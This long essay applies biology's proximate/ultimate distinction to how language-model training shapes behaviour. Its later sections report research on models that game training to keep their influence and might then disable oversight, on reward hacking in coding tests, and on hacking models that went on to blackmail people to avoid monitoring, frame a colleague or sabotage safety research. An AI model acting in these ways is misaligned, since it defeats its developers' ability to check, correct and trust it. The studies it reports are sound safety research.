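Calling the questions "levels" can suggest a ranking, because one level is usually above or below another. Dewsbury listed Sherman among the writers who had treated the questions as a hierarchy, implying that one was of a higher order. In a 1992 article, Dewsbury had preferred to call them complementary, each valuable in its own domain. By 1999 he was also concerned that the two-part distinction seemed to be replacing Tinbergen's four problems. Even if nobody intended a ranking, this change could make it easier for researchers to forget development, which is a separate problem in Tinbergen's scheme but is grouped with mechanism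 under "proximate".

John Alcock and Sherman replied in 1994 that the dichotomy implies no difference in importance. They were right about the implication, but Dewsbury was partly worried about how the terms affect people who use them, and a definition cannot settle that. Researchers could easily test the effect by giving students the same pair of explanations, labelled "proximate" and "ultimate" for half the students and "individual" and "evolutionary" for the rest, and asking which explanation they found more satisfying.

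Jerry Hogan, one of the textbook's editors, returned to the subject in 2015. He quoted a dictionary that defines "level" as a position or rank on a scale, and argued that nobody can rank Tinbergen's questions "on any reasonable scale". He also recalled Daniel Lehrman, the critic of Lorenz, remarking that when competent scientists argue over an issue for years, it must eventually become obvious that they do not disagree about the facts.

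Hogan's claim is too strong, because three of the four questions can reasonably be ordered by time. Bergman and Beehner found a note in which Tinbergen himself divided the question "what makes this happen?" into causation, development and evolution, which he described as "differing in the time scale involved". Survival value, the fourth question, concerns what happens after the behaviour, so it is not farther back in time, though textbooks also call it ultimate. Hogan is right that the questions have no fixed order of importance.

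#### Ranking in the other direction

Molecules, cells and whole animals form levels because each is made of the one before. "Proximate" and "ultimate" are not levels of this kind, because selection is not made of hormones in the way that a bird is made of cells. MacDougall-Shackleton found biologists using "levels of analysis" for levels of organisation, for the proximate-ultimate distinction and for Tinbergen's four questions.

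People also treat explanations at some levels of size as superior to those at others. When a songbird hears another bird of its species sing, cells in the hearing regions of its forebrain switch on a gene called ZENK. One hypothesis is that these regions store memories of songs. In zebra finches, the strength of the response is related to how accurately the bird learned its song. Another hypothesis is that the response reflects attention, since playing the same song from a different loudspeaker increased it. The two hypotheses are compatible, and both are proximate explanations.

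Over the years, several anonymous reviewers told MacDougall-Shackleton that neither hypothesis explained anything because nobody knew what was happening inside the cells. MacDougall-Shackleton calls this "reductionist snobbery" and notes that some biologists also openly value proximate explanations over ultimate ones. *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?* mentions critics who call proximate explanations "more explanatory". Their preference for proximate explanations, despite the word "ultimate", suggests that people rank the questions mainly by what they have been trained to study.

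### Which questions biologists actually study

If the word "ultimate" had pushed biologists towards evolutionary questions, published research should show it. The available evidence comes from the judgements of experienced biologists, not systematic counts of papers. In a foreword to the textbook by Bolhuis and colleagues, Hinde recalls that ethologists mainly studied causation and development until Wilson's book appeared in the 1970s. Behavioural ecology then "took center stage", models of motivation disappeared, and many people felt that neglecting mechanisms and development had made the subject poorer. Hinde had been on the losing side of Wilson's forecast, but his account agrees with Taborsky's, and Bolhuis and colleagues also describe a shift from mechanism to function.

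Bergman and Beehner write that most manuscripts on animal behaviour now concern the current consequences of behaviour. If so, saying that ultimate questions now dominate the field is misleading, because a behaviour's current usefulness is not by itself an ultimate explanation of it. A field could publish mostly studies of current benefits and neglect both mechanisms and evolutionary history.

Even a reliable count would not show that the word "ultimate" caused the shift. Hinde mentions other causes. W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection offered a new approach to social behaviour, game theory gave biologists new tools, and they could compare how animals forage with the most efficient way to forage. Young researchers had good reason to take up the new methods, whatever their teachers called the questions.

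Some of the neglect may have come from practical difficulty rather than prestige. Stuhrmann quotes the primatologist Donald Stone Sade, who thought the most insidious weakness of sociobiological theory was that inventing models was easier than collecting the data to test them. Sade wanted more resources for long-term fieldwork, a research priority he based on a shortage of evidence, not on the rank of a question.

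### Other names for the same questions

Replacing "ultimate" with "distal" would remove the suggestion of finality, but would keep only the contrast in time. A songbird's first summer is more distal than this morning's weather, yet both are proximate causes of what it does today. Thierry, who raised the point about "distal", wanted biologists to drop the dichotomy altogether rather than replace the term.

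Ariew recommends "evolutionary explanation", and Mayr had mostly changed to "evolutionary" by 1993. This term names the subject of the explanation and covers mutation, migration between populations and drift as well as selection, which "ultimate" does only on some readings. Laland and colleagues point out that the two commentaries on their work that defended "ultimate" disagreed about drift, which Dickins and Barton would include but Gardner would not. The main risk of "evolutionary" is that readers may think only of genes and overlook inherited traditions like the lapwings' choice of fields.

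Haig and Laland's group prefer to speak separately of mechanism, function and evolutionary history. This removes the ambiguity that Haig found in "ultimate", and none of the three terms sounds superior. But "function" is also ambiguous. Bolhuis and colleagues warn that biologists use it in many ways, and a reader may not know whether it means a present benefit or the effect for which selection favoured a trait.

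Bergman and Beehner would reduce all explanations of behaviour to causes, which come before the behaviour, and consequences, which come after it. The term "consequence" has the merit of leaving open whether the effect was good, bad or neutral. But because they hold that selection only sorts traits, as a sieve sorts stones, and does not cause them, they have to classify past selection under "historical consequences".

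The comparison fails at an important point because stones don't breed. Selection among animals affects which combinations of traits are likely to arise later, as Neander argued. Bergman and Beehner themselves accept that the variation in one generation results partly from selection in the previous one.

Four facts about warblers show what each vocabulary keeps apart. ("Evolutionary" would replace "ultimate" in the second column without changing any other entry.)

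| Fact | Proximate or ultimate | Proximal or distal | Mechanism, function or history | Cause or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening days make a bird ready to leave | Proximate | Proximal | Mechanism | Cause |
| Its brain developed three summers ago | Proximate | More distal | Mechanism, including development | Cause |
| Past winters killed birds that stayed | Ultimate | Distal | History and past function | Historical consequence |
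| Next winter will kill birds that stay | Neither | Neither | Function, as current utility | Current consequence |

Separate words for mechanism, function and history are the most informative, and they work best when a present benefit might be confused with a past one. "Proximate" and "evolutionary" are better for drawing the single distinction between what happens in an individual's life and what happens to a population over generations.

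### The argument without the word

The case for two types of question doesn't depend on the word "ultimate". The argument that the two kinds of explanation don't compete requires that one explain what an individual does and the other explain how common a trait is. Replacing "ultimate" with "evolutionary" doesn't change the meaning of any premise, and the conclusion still follows. None of the premises is about remoteness, completeness or importance.

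Alcock and Sherman could separate the two questions using the term "ultimate", and Laland and colleagues would do so without it. They disagree about whether the term is useful enough to justify the misunderstandings it causes. It probably isn't for new work, since "evolutionary" is more exact. Readers will still find "ultimate" in the older literature, and will need to check in each case whether the writer means a trait's history, its past function or only its present use.

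## What the distinction means for a trained AI system

A language model has a mechanism that turns a prompt into an answer, and a training history that produced the mechanism. An account of the mechanism is a proximate explanation. An account of the training may not be an ultimate one, because training changes a single system, whereas selection changes the make-up of a population.

### How a language model is made

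A language model is a neural network, a set of artificial neurons that pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths. These strengths, called parameters, are random at first. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in passages from a vast collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent adjusts each parameter slightly so that the network would have given a higher probability to the words that actually came next. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) puts the number of these adjustments in the trillions.

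Developers then train the model to behave as they want. They may start by having it imitate sample answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a test or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training pressure is whatever in the data, the reward or the loss (the measure of prediction error) makes some behaviours more likely as training goes on.

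Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the mechanism that training has produced. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for causal, falsifiable explanations of a model. For example, a researcher might find an artificial neuron that becomes active when a model is about to write French, then check whether increasing its activity produces more French. A physiologist who puts lamps over an aviary in midwinter is running the same kind of test.

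### Is training development or evolution?

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) applies Tinbergen's four questions to machines, using a table laid out like Nesse's. It classes training as part of development, along with engineers' design choices and whatever a machine learns in use. It treats the spread of designs as evolution. For instance, developers copy trading programs that make money, and driverless cars that don't put their own passengers first may sell badly and become rare. Inheritance is much more flexible than in animals, because one software update can give millions of cars the same new behaviour.

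He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) divide the questions in much the same way. They want researchers to study models at several levels, as neuroscientists study brains, and they ask which training data and methods gave a model its behaviour (development) and which incentives shaped the models that now dominate (evolution). *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), a paper by neuroscientists, also describes comparing networks at different points in training with stages of brain development. *The curious case of developmental BERTology* (2020) treats training as an individual's experience, but treats a network's architecture, and to a large degree its starting parameters, as the product of evolution.

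Other researchers compare training to evolution. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, likes to adapt the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In her version, nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply the idea of selection within a single model. The units selected are "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the model does. For example, a pattern might make a robot reach for litter whenever it sees some. If reaching for litter earns reward, training strengthens the pattern and so gives it more influence over the robot's actions. The counterpart of fitness is how much a pattern's own actions cause it to have influence once the developers deploy the model.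 A pattern can gain this influence, for example, by earning reward or by helping the model pass the developers' tests, because developers may retrain or hold back a model that fails.

| Proposal | Counterpart of development | Counterpart of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Rahwan and colleagues | Engineering, training and learning in use | Spread of designs through copying and markets |
| He and colleagues | Training data, methods and architecture | Incentives that shaped the dominant models |
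| *The curious case of developmental BERTology* | Training | Architecture and, largely, starting parameters |
| Saphra | None | Training |
| Mallen and Shlegeris | None | Selection of patterns within one model |

Which mapping to use depends on what we want to explain. Suppose an AI assistant declines to diagnose illnesses. Its own training explains why this assistant declines. This explanation is proximate because it concerns the life of one individual. To explain why most assistants on the market decline, we have to compare the designs that companies kept and copied with those they dropped. That question is about a population, so Rahwan and colleagues' mapping is the closest to the biological distinction.

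Saphra and the others nevertheless have a reason for comparing training with evolution. A gull inherits a great deal before it learns anything, whereas developers usually start with random parameters, so training has to supply what both evolution and learning supply in an animal. Ordinary training does not separate the two, but *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes networks in which researchers applied an evolutionary procedure and ordinary learning to the same connections in separate steps. The evolved networks did not perform detectably better at the outset, but they learned about ten times faster.

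Training is development that works partly by selection. It happens to one individual, but explaining behaviour by training pressure resembles explaining it by natural selection, because both refer to the consequences of earlier behaviour. The same is true of explaining a pigeon's pecking at a disc by the grain that earlier pecks produced.

### The odds of a rewarded action

In one idealised case the comparison with selection is exact. Suppose a model chooses between actions A and B in a single situation, and training can adjust the probability of each action separately. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model takes each action in each situation. Many reinforcement learning methods use a policy gradient, which changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The natural policy gradient is a version that measures the size of a change by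 its effect on the probabilities rather than on the parameters.

*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the resulting rule. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every action by exp(η × the action's value), where η is the step size and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, to the power x. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The rescaling cancels out of the odds, so if an action's value is simply its reward,

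new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(η × (reward for A − reward for B))

If the difference in reward is fixed, the odds of A grow by the same factor at every step. With a difference of 1 and η of 0.0488, the factor is 1.05, and A rises from 1% to 50% in about 94 steps. This matches the number of generations that a type with a 5% advantage in offspring took to make the same rise.

Game theorists call this process the replicator dynamics, an equation in which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) starts from this equation. The natural policy gradient applies the same principle one step at a time. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions a "population-policy equivalence", which lets us treat one learner's 30% chance of taking an action as 30% of a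 population taking it.

In tasks with several steps, the value of an action depends on what the model tends to do next, so it changes during training. The comparison with natural selection still holds, because the value of a peacock's long tail also changed with the number of peahens that preferred long tails.

The more common form of policy gradient differs from biological selection even in this simple case. As Hennes and colleagues show, it multiplies each adjustment by the action's current probability, so rare actions become more likely very slowly. Under the natural policy gradient, an action's rise from 1% to 10% probability takes about 52% of the steps needed to go from 1% to 50%. Under the common form, it takes about 88%, provided the steps are small.

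Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the consequences with a coin-matching game. The learner won by choosing the same side as an opponent who played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. With the ordinary rule, the learner was slow to switch to tails because it had almost stopped choosing tails by the time the opponent changed. A method equivalent to the natural rule adapted much faster. An early reward can therefore still affect behaviour long after it has stopped.

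*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about a mixture of several fixed policies. Suppose two of them earn the same reward and the others earn less. Under the natural rule, the ratio between the two stays the same, as it would for two equally fit types in a large population. Under the ordinary rule, the ratio shifts further towards whichever was more common at the start. So one behaviour can prevail only because it started out more common, even though another earns just as much reward. Someone who assumed that training works like natural selection would mistakenly look for an advantage in reward to explain this.

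### Where the comparison breaks down

#### Shared parameters

The formula assumes that training can change what a model does in one situation without changing what it does in any other. In a real language model, the same parameters help produce every answer, so rewarding one behaviour can change many others.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which this effect is extreme. They fine-tuned a small Google model on 1,500 sample answers to multiple-choice questions, each labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". In half the samples, a character called Alice answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions. In the other half, a character called Bob did the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest of the time.

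The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding only correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets differed only in their label. When the researchers rewarded the B questions instead, the model came to answer as Bob and refused the A questions.

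If the probabilities had been separate, training on A questions could not have affected responses to B questions. The refusals are a by-product of reinforcement learning. Nobody rewarded them, but the policy that produced them earned reward elsewhere.

#### No population

Training changes a single network, so there are no individuals to compare, whereas the warblers that left could be compared with those that stayed. Reinforcement learning instead compares different answers from the same model and makes the better ones more likely. Selection therefore acts on behaviours rather than individuals.

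Like natural selection, reinforcement learning can only favour what already occurs. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that some behaviours would earn current models more reward but were never reinforced, because the models never tried them during training. In pretraining, by contrast, gradient descent compares the model's predictions with the text and calculates a useful change directly, so a better variant doesn't have to occur first.

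#### Imitation of text

Pretraining pushes a model towards writing what people tend to write. A model that apologises after a mistake may do so because people do, and people's reasons for apologising have their own history. The closest biological parallel is a tradition like the lapwings' choice of fields.

The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* lists pretraining on human text among many differences between AI training and natural selection. It argues that because models need to represent concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, those concepts are more likely to shape the models' motivations. It also accepts that a system could represent a concept without being motivated by it.

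Imitation can also explain how well a model performs. McCoy and others, whose work He and colleagues describe, call their approach "teleological" because they start from the task on which developers trained the model. When a model decodes a simple cipher, they would first consider which words are probable given the training text, before looking for a dedicated decoding mechanism. This approach predicts that the model will decode a common phrase more reliably than an odd one, even if both need exactly the same steps. The prediction is based on what the model was trained to do, and a researcher could test it without examining the model's internals.

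#### Designers with intentions

The question "what for?" can have a literal answer when asked about a model, because developers have goals. Rahwan and colleagues note that algorithms have "a designer with an objective in the background". In this respect, training differs from natural selection but resembles dog breeding, since breeders have intentions too.

Developers write down the objective on which they train a network, which gives them an advantage over biologists, who have to reconstruct what selection favoured. However, the written objective is not the same as the intention behind it. For example, developers may want accurate answers but reward answers that graders like. Their intention then explains why they chose the reward, and the reward explains which answers became more likely, so the intention alone does not explain what the model does.

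#### Several stages in sequence

A developer typically puts a model through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each with its own training pressure. A behaviour may come from one of these stages or from several together. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, the behaviour needed both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning tied correct answers on A questions to refusals on B questions, and reinforcement learning then made that combination dominant.

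The order of events within a stage can matter as well. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a model penalised early on for a crude shortcut might never try a subtler version that would have received more reward. They think this path dependence is plausible, and concede that if it is strong, their theoretical model would not be much use for prediction. Even without path dependence, they treat selection as crucial but not overriding, because a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning still affects its behaviour afterwards. Biologists reached a similar position about developmental bias.

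### From rewards in training to behaviour in deployment

Biologists usually reason from present effects to past selection. AI developers more often reason in the other direction, from what they rewarded in training to a prediction of what the model will do in deployment. Both inferences need the continuity assumption, which for a model is that a behaviour has much the same effects in deployment as those for which training favoured it.

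A model's circumstances can change on the day its developers release it, even more abruptly than those of the turtles that hatch near hotel lights. Barzdukas and colleagues built two further models to show how this might go wrong. One of them could receive questions with six different labels. After reinforcement learning on any three labels, it refused to answer questions with the other three. A developer who tested it only on the tasks used in training would have seen improvement and missed the refusals.

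The other model received questions marked with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved its answers to those, but it still did badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 tasks. This is a problem for the proposal to keep a model reliable by continuing to train it on recent work, because each round might affect only the period it covers.

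The researchers designed these failures and do not expect natural ones to look much like them. The results show that a model can succeed in training and still behave differently elsewhere, but not how often this happens. The effect also appeared in other models, one of them with 27 billion parameters, and when the two kinds of task were different exams, so it is not limited to one small model or to artificial labels. The labels represent a distinction that leading models can often make, between an artificial test and genuine use.

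Even a perfect record in training may be compatible with several motives, just as reciprocal altruism is. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of system that could earn the maximum reward. One seeks reward itself, or something closely tied to it. Another has a long-term aim and earns reward only because doing so helps it reach deployment with its influence intact. The third has a mix of narrower motives that happen to suit its training tasks.

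These systems behave the same way in training and so earn the same rewards, but they could act very differently afterwards. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen argues that this difference is the main reason to care about a model's motives. A system with long-term aims might try to disable human oversight once it had the chance, while a system made up of narrow habits would be unlikely to carry out such an unfamiliar plan competently. These are predictions from a theoretical model, and nobody has yet shown which kind of system ordinary training tends to produce.

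In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) similarly argue, citing Tinbergen, that researchers should study AI agents by observing them and changing their surroundings, not just by scoring results. In their example, two negotiators win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A reward that depended only on the discount would favour both strategies equally. To find out which an agent uses, a tester would have to put it in a situation where the two strategies lead to different actions.

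Behaviour may also change after training ends. In a follow-up, Mallen accepts that the selection model leaves out reflection, a system's own reasoning about what to pursue, and says that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motives. Mallen also expects that systems which share memories and communicate will pass habits to one another, much as people do. The more this happens, the harder it will be to predict a model's behaviour from its training rewards alone.

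An assistant's useful habit might have come from developers rewarding that habit, from imitating text, or as a by-product of another reward. People outside the company who infer from the habit's usefulness that developers rewarded it therefore need separate evidence, as biologists do, for the fifth premise of the biological argument, that the advantage is what made the trait common.

### Evidence from training histories

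Such evidence can be much easier to get for a model than for a species. Developers can save checkpoints, copies of the parameters at intervals during training, which, unlike fossils, can still be run. They can also rerun the training from a different random start, or retrain a model without certain texts and see whether a behaviour disappears. If it does, those texts contributed to it. They may also have contributed to a behaviour that persists, because the remaining texts could have been enough to produce it.

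In a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra complained that researchers were neglecting this kind of evidence. For centuries, she wrote, Europeans thought a bird that fed a cuckoo chick was being hospitable, and only an evolutionary account made clear that the cuckoo was exploiting it. Saphra argued that researchers who examine only a finished model can make up equally pleasing stories. A structure inside the model may have been useful early in training and be vestigial now, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect that never did anything.

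Saphra gave an example from her own work, in which she and her colleagues repeatedly trained text classifiers from different random starts. The resulting models fell into separate clusters that handled new text differently. The researchers suspected that some runs had become trapped, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. Saved checkpoints helped distinguish these possibilities. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some others moved to the better one.

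#### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues went further and intervened in the training. They studied BERT, an older type of language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Components called attention heads determine which other words the model draws on as it processes each word. Some heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as those linking "ugly" to "nests" or "nests" to "builds".

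There was already some evidence that BERT needs these heads, since removing them from a trained model does more harm than removing others. But Chen and colleagues noted that a model can fail after a removal because it disrupts everything connected to the missing part. They also compared models trained from different random starts and found that those with more of this grammatical structure were not better at language tasks.

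In each run, the model abruptly began attending to grammatically related words as the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, it became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To find out whether the improvement depended on this attention, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded it. These are the average results of three runs after 100,000 steps. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

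| Grammatical attention | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the attention throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar, which is good evidence that the improvement normally depends on that attention. The evidence is not conclusive, because the penalty may have removed useful information besides grammar. Words related by grammar are often close together and help to predict each other for other reasons.

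Encouraging the grammatical attention reduced the loss early in training but left the model with a much higher loss later. An advantage that helps explain why a structure arises can therefore fail to reflect its value in the finished model. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes with another strategy, which emerged at about 6,000 steps when they suppressed the grammatical attention. Suppressing the attention briefly seems to give that strategy time to develop, though the resulting advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the suppression lasted too long, the grammatical attention never appeared suddenly as it usually does.

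To do the same for gulls, a biologist would have to rerun their evolution and suppress shell removal for the first few thousand generations. The BERT experiment is still closer to embryology than to the study of selection because, like the axolotl experiment, it changed how an individual developed and recorded what was missing from the result.

#### Later work and its limits

By 2025 Saphra was using variation between training runs as a research tool. If a structure and a behaviour are correlated across many runs that differ only in their random starts, they are probably connected. In the Quanta interview, she says that most of her colleagues study how a model works, whereas she wants to know why it works that way. Mayr also used the words "how" and "why" for his distinction, but Saphra's "why" is about the development of one model.

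She also described neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class of picture, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but the networks performed better when researchers prevented them from forming during training. Barzdukas and colleagues extended this approach to reinforcement learning in their 2026 experiments. Their model gave its name in every answer, so they could track the rise of Alice from one stage of training to the next.

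These methods depend on access to training records. Saphra recommended MultiBERTs, Pythia and Mistral, which are sets of language models with public checkpoints, but companies rarely share checkpoints of their own models. Researchers even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model. Without those records, an outsider who wants to explain a commercial model's behaviour by its training has to infer the training pressure from the model's current behaviour.

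## Two kinds of explanation for the same model behaviour

Language models sometimes make up facts and state them confidently, which is called hallucination. They also sometimes earn high scores in training without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. For both behaviours, researchers have evidence about the training pressure that favours them and some evidence about the mechanism inside the model, so we can check how much we can learn about one from the other.

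### Why training favours a confident guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper traces such errors to both main stages of training.

The errors begin in pretraining. A model that produced only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, so where a model can't tell them apart, it will produce errors. This happens with birthdays, because nothing else about a person indicates the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model just after pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text is true. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict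 text poorly.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

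They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score from giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper lists it as 2, which does not match its own formula.)

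| Chance of being correct | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

This explanation is weakest where it connects the tests to training. A benchmark score does not itself adjust a model's parameters, so it affects behaviour only if developers also train on questions scored in the same way, or use benchmark results to choose which version to release and which designs to copy. The second route is closest to an ultimate explanation because it concerns a population of models. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises the score, but they don't measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from this pressure.

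### A circuit for known and unknown names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes the mechanism in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company's researchers studied features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

One test used the name Michael Batkin, which the model does not know. Given an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport, without any conversation formatting, the model filled in "pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said that it could find no record of such a person.

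The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default whenever the model replies to a user. Unfamiliar names make them more active. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they weakened these features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word like "Hypothetical". Other interventions failed, including activating the "unknown name" features, which did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers generally had to push features far beyond their normal levels to see an interesting effect.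 They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit helps explain a hallucination that nobody induced. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known, it responded that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model did not have the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

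How tests are scored can't explain why the model guessed about Karpathy but not about Batson, because a wrong answer would have earned the same score in both cases. The circuit explains this difference, but not why models from many companies guess when they are unsure.

### Different remedies

If models hallucinate because tests reward guessing, the remedy is to change the scoring. Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that developers already compete on to penalise wrong answers, because another specialised hallucination test would have little influence by comparison.

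The circuit suggests narrower remedies. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name acts as a sign that the model knows the answer, and for Karpathy's papers that sign was misleading. Developers could train the model on obscure questions about famous people, or have it look up an answer whenever the "known answer" features are only weakly active. The Anthropic researchers didn't test either remedy, and their interventions on a few prompts don't show that either would work in general.

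Each explanation also reveals a risk in the other's remedy. A penalty would favour abstaining, but several mechanisms could make a model abstain more, and some would be bad. Another note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that "I don't know" features became more active when the model played a child, even though it could have answered correctly. A feature related to the difficulty of a problem also affected them. A model trained under heavy penalties might therefore learn to decline any question that looks hard. If a developer repaired the circuit but kept rewarding guesses, further training might undo the repair.

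Some false answers need a different remedy. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters, which makes letters hard to count. A penalty for false answers might have made DeepSeek-V3 decline the question, but DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, reached the correct answer of one by spelling the word letter by letter.

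#### Current rates

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. In October 2026 the firm released a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

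On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and refusals. In late 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

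The size of the penalty could change which model ranks first. Suppose a model with a 4% hallucination rate competes with Claude Fable 5.2, and neither changes its behaviour. The first model would need 79% accuracy to match Claude Fable 5.2's score with no penalty, about 68% with a one-point penalty, and about 49% with a three-point penalty.

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it distinguishes well between questions it can and can't answer correctly, or because it declines to answer nearly all of them, so the rate alone doesn't identify the mechanism. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

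### When reward hacking spreads

A model learning to write programs usually earns reward by passing automated tests, which it can sometimes do without solving the problem. In late 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned such tricks in the company's own coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt described the tricks as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still used them but did not start misbehaving elsewhere.

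Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the prompt contained hints about these hacks. In one condition, the prompt added that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. In a control condition, they closed the loopholes. They trained five models in each condition.

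They then tested the models on matters unrelated to programming. An automated auditor held conversations with each model, and a judge scored them for eight kinds of misbehaviour. In a second test, the model could use blackmail to stop people from installing a system to monitor it. In a third, it was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial regulations. The overall score averaged these ten measures, and a higher score meant worse behaviour.

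Without the added permission, the models that learned to hack ended up hacking almost every time. Their misbehaviour scores rose as the hacking began and finished between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that hacked with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

The reward and the hacks were the same with and without permission, but the models acquired different dispositions. A plausible explanation is that human-written text associates cheating with bad character. Rewarding a model for cheating against its developers' wishes would then strengthen that character along with the cheating, whereas a model that hacks with permission is only following instructions. Jose and Stastny also think pretraining probably creates this link, and they cite work by Wang and colleagues that found features for a misaligned persona that control this kind of spread from specific bad behaviour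 to broader character.

#### What the model says about hacking

Jose and Stastny next tried to give the model the same permission in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix loopholes. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, held that view when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks.

But when these models learned to hack, they behaved worse than the models without the documents. Their four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than all five runs without the documents. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of all four scoring higher than the other five would have been 1 in 126. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misbehaviour instead of breaking it. They used only one base model and one set of tasks, so this may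 not hold for others.

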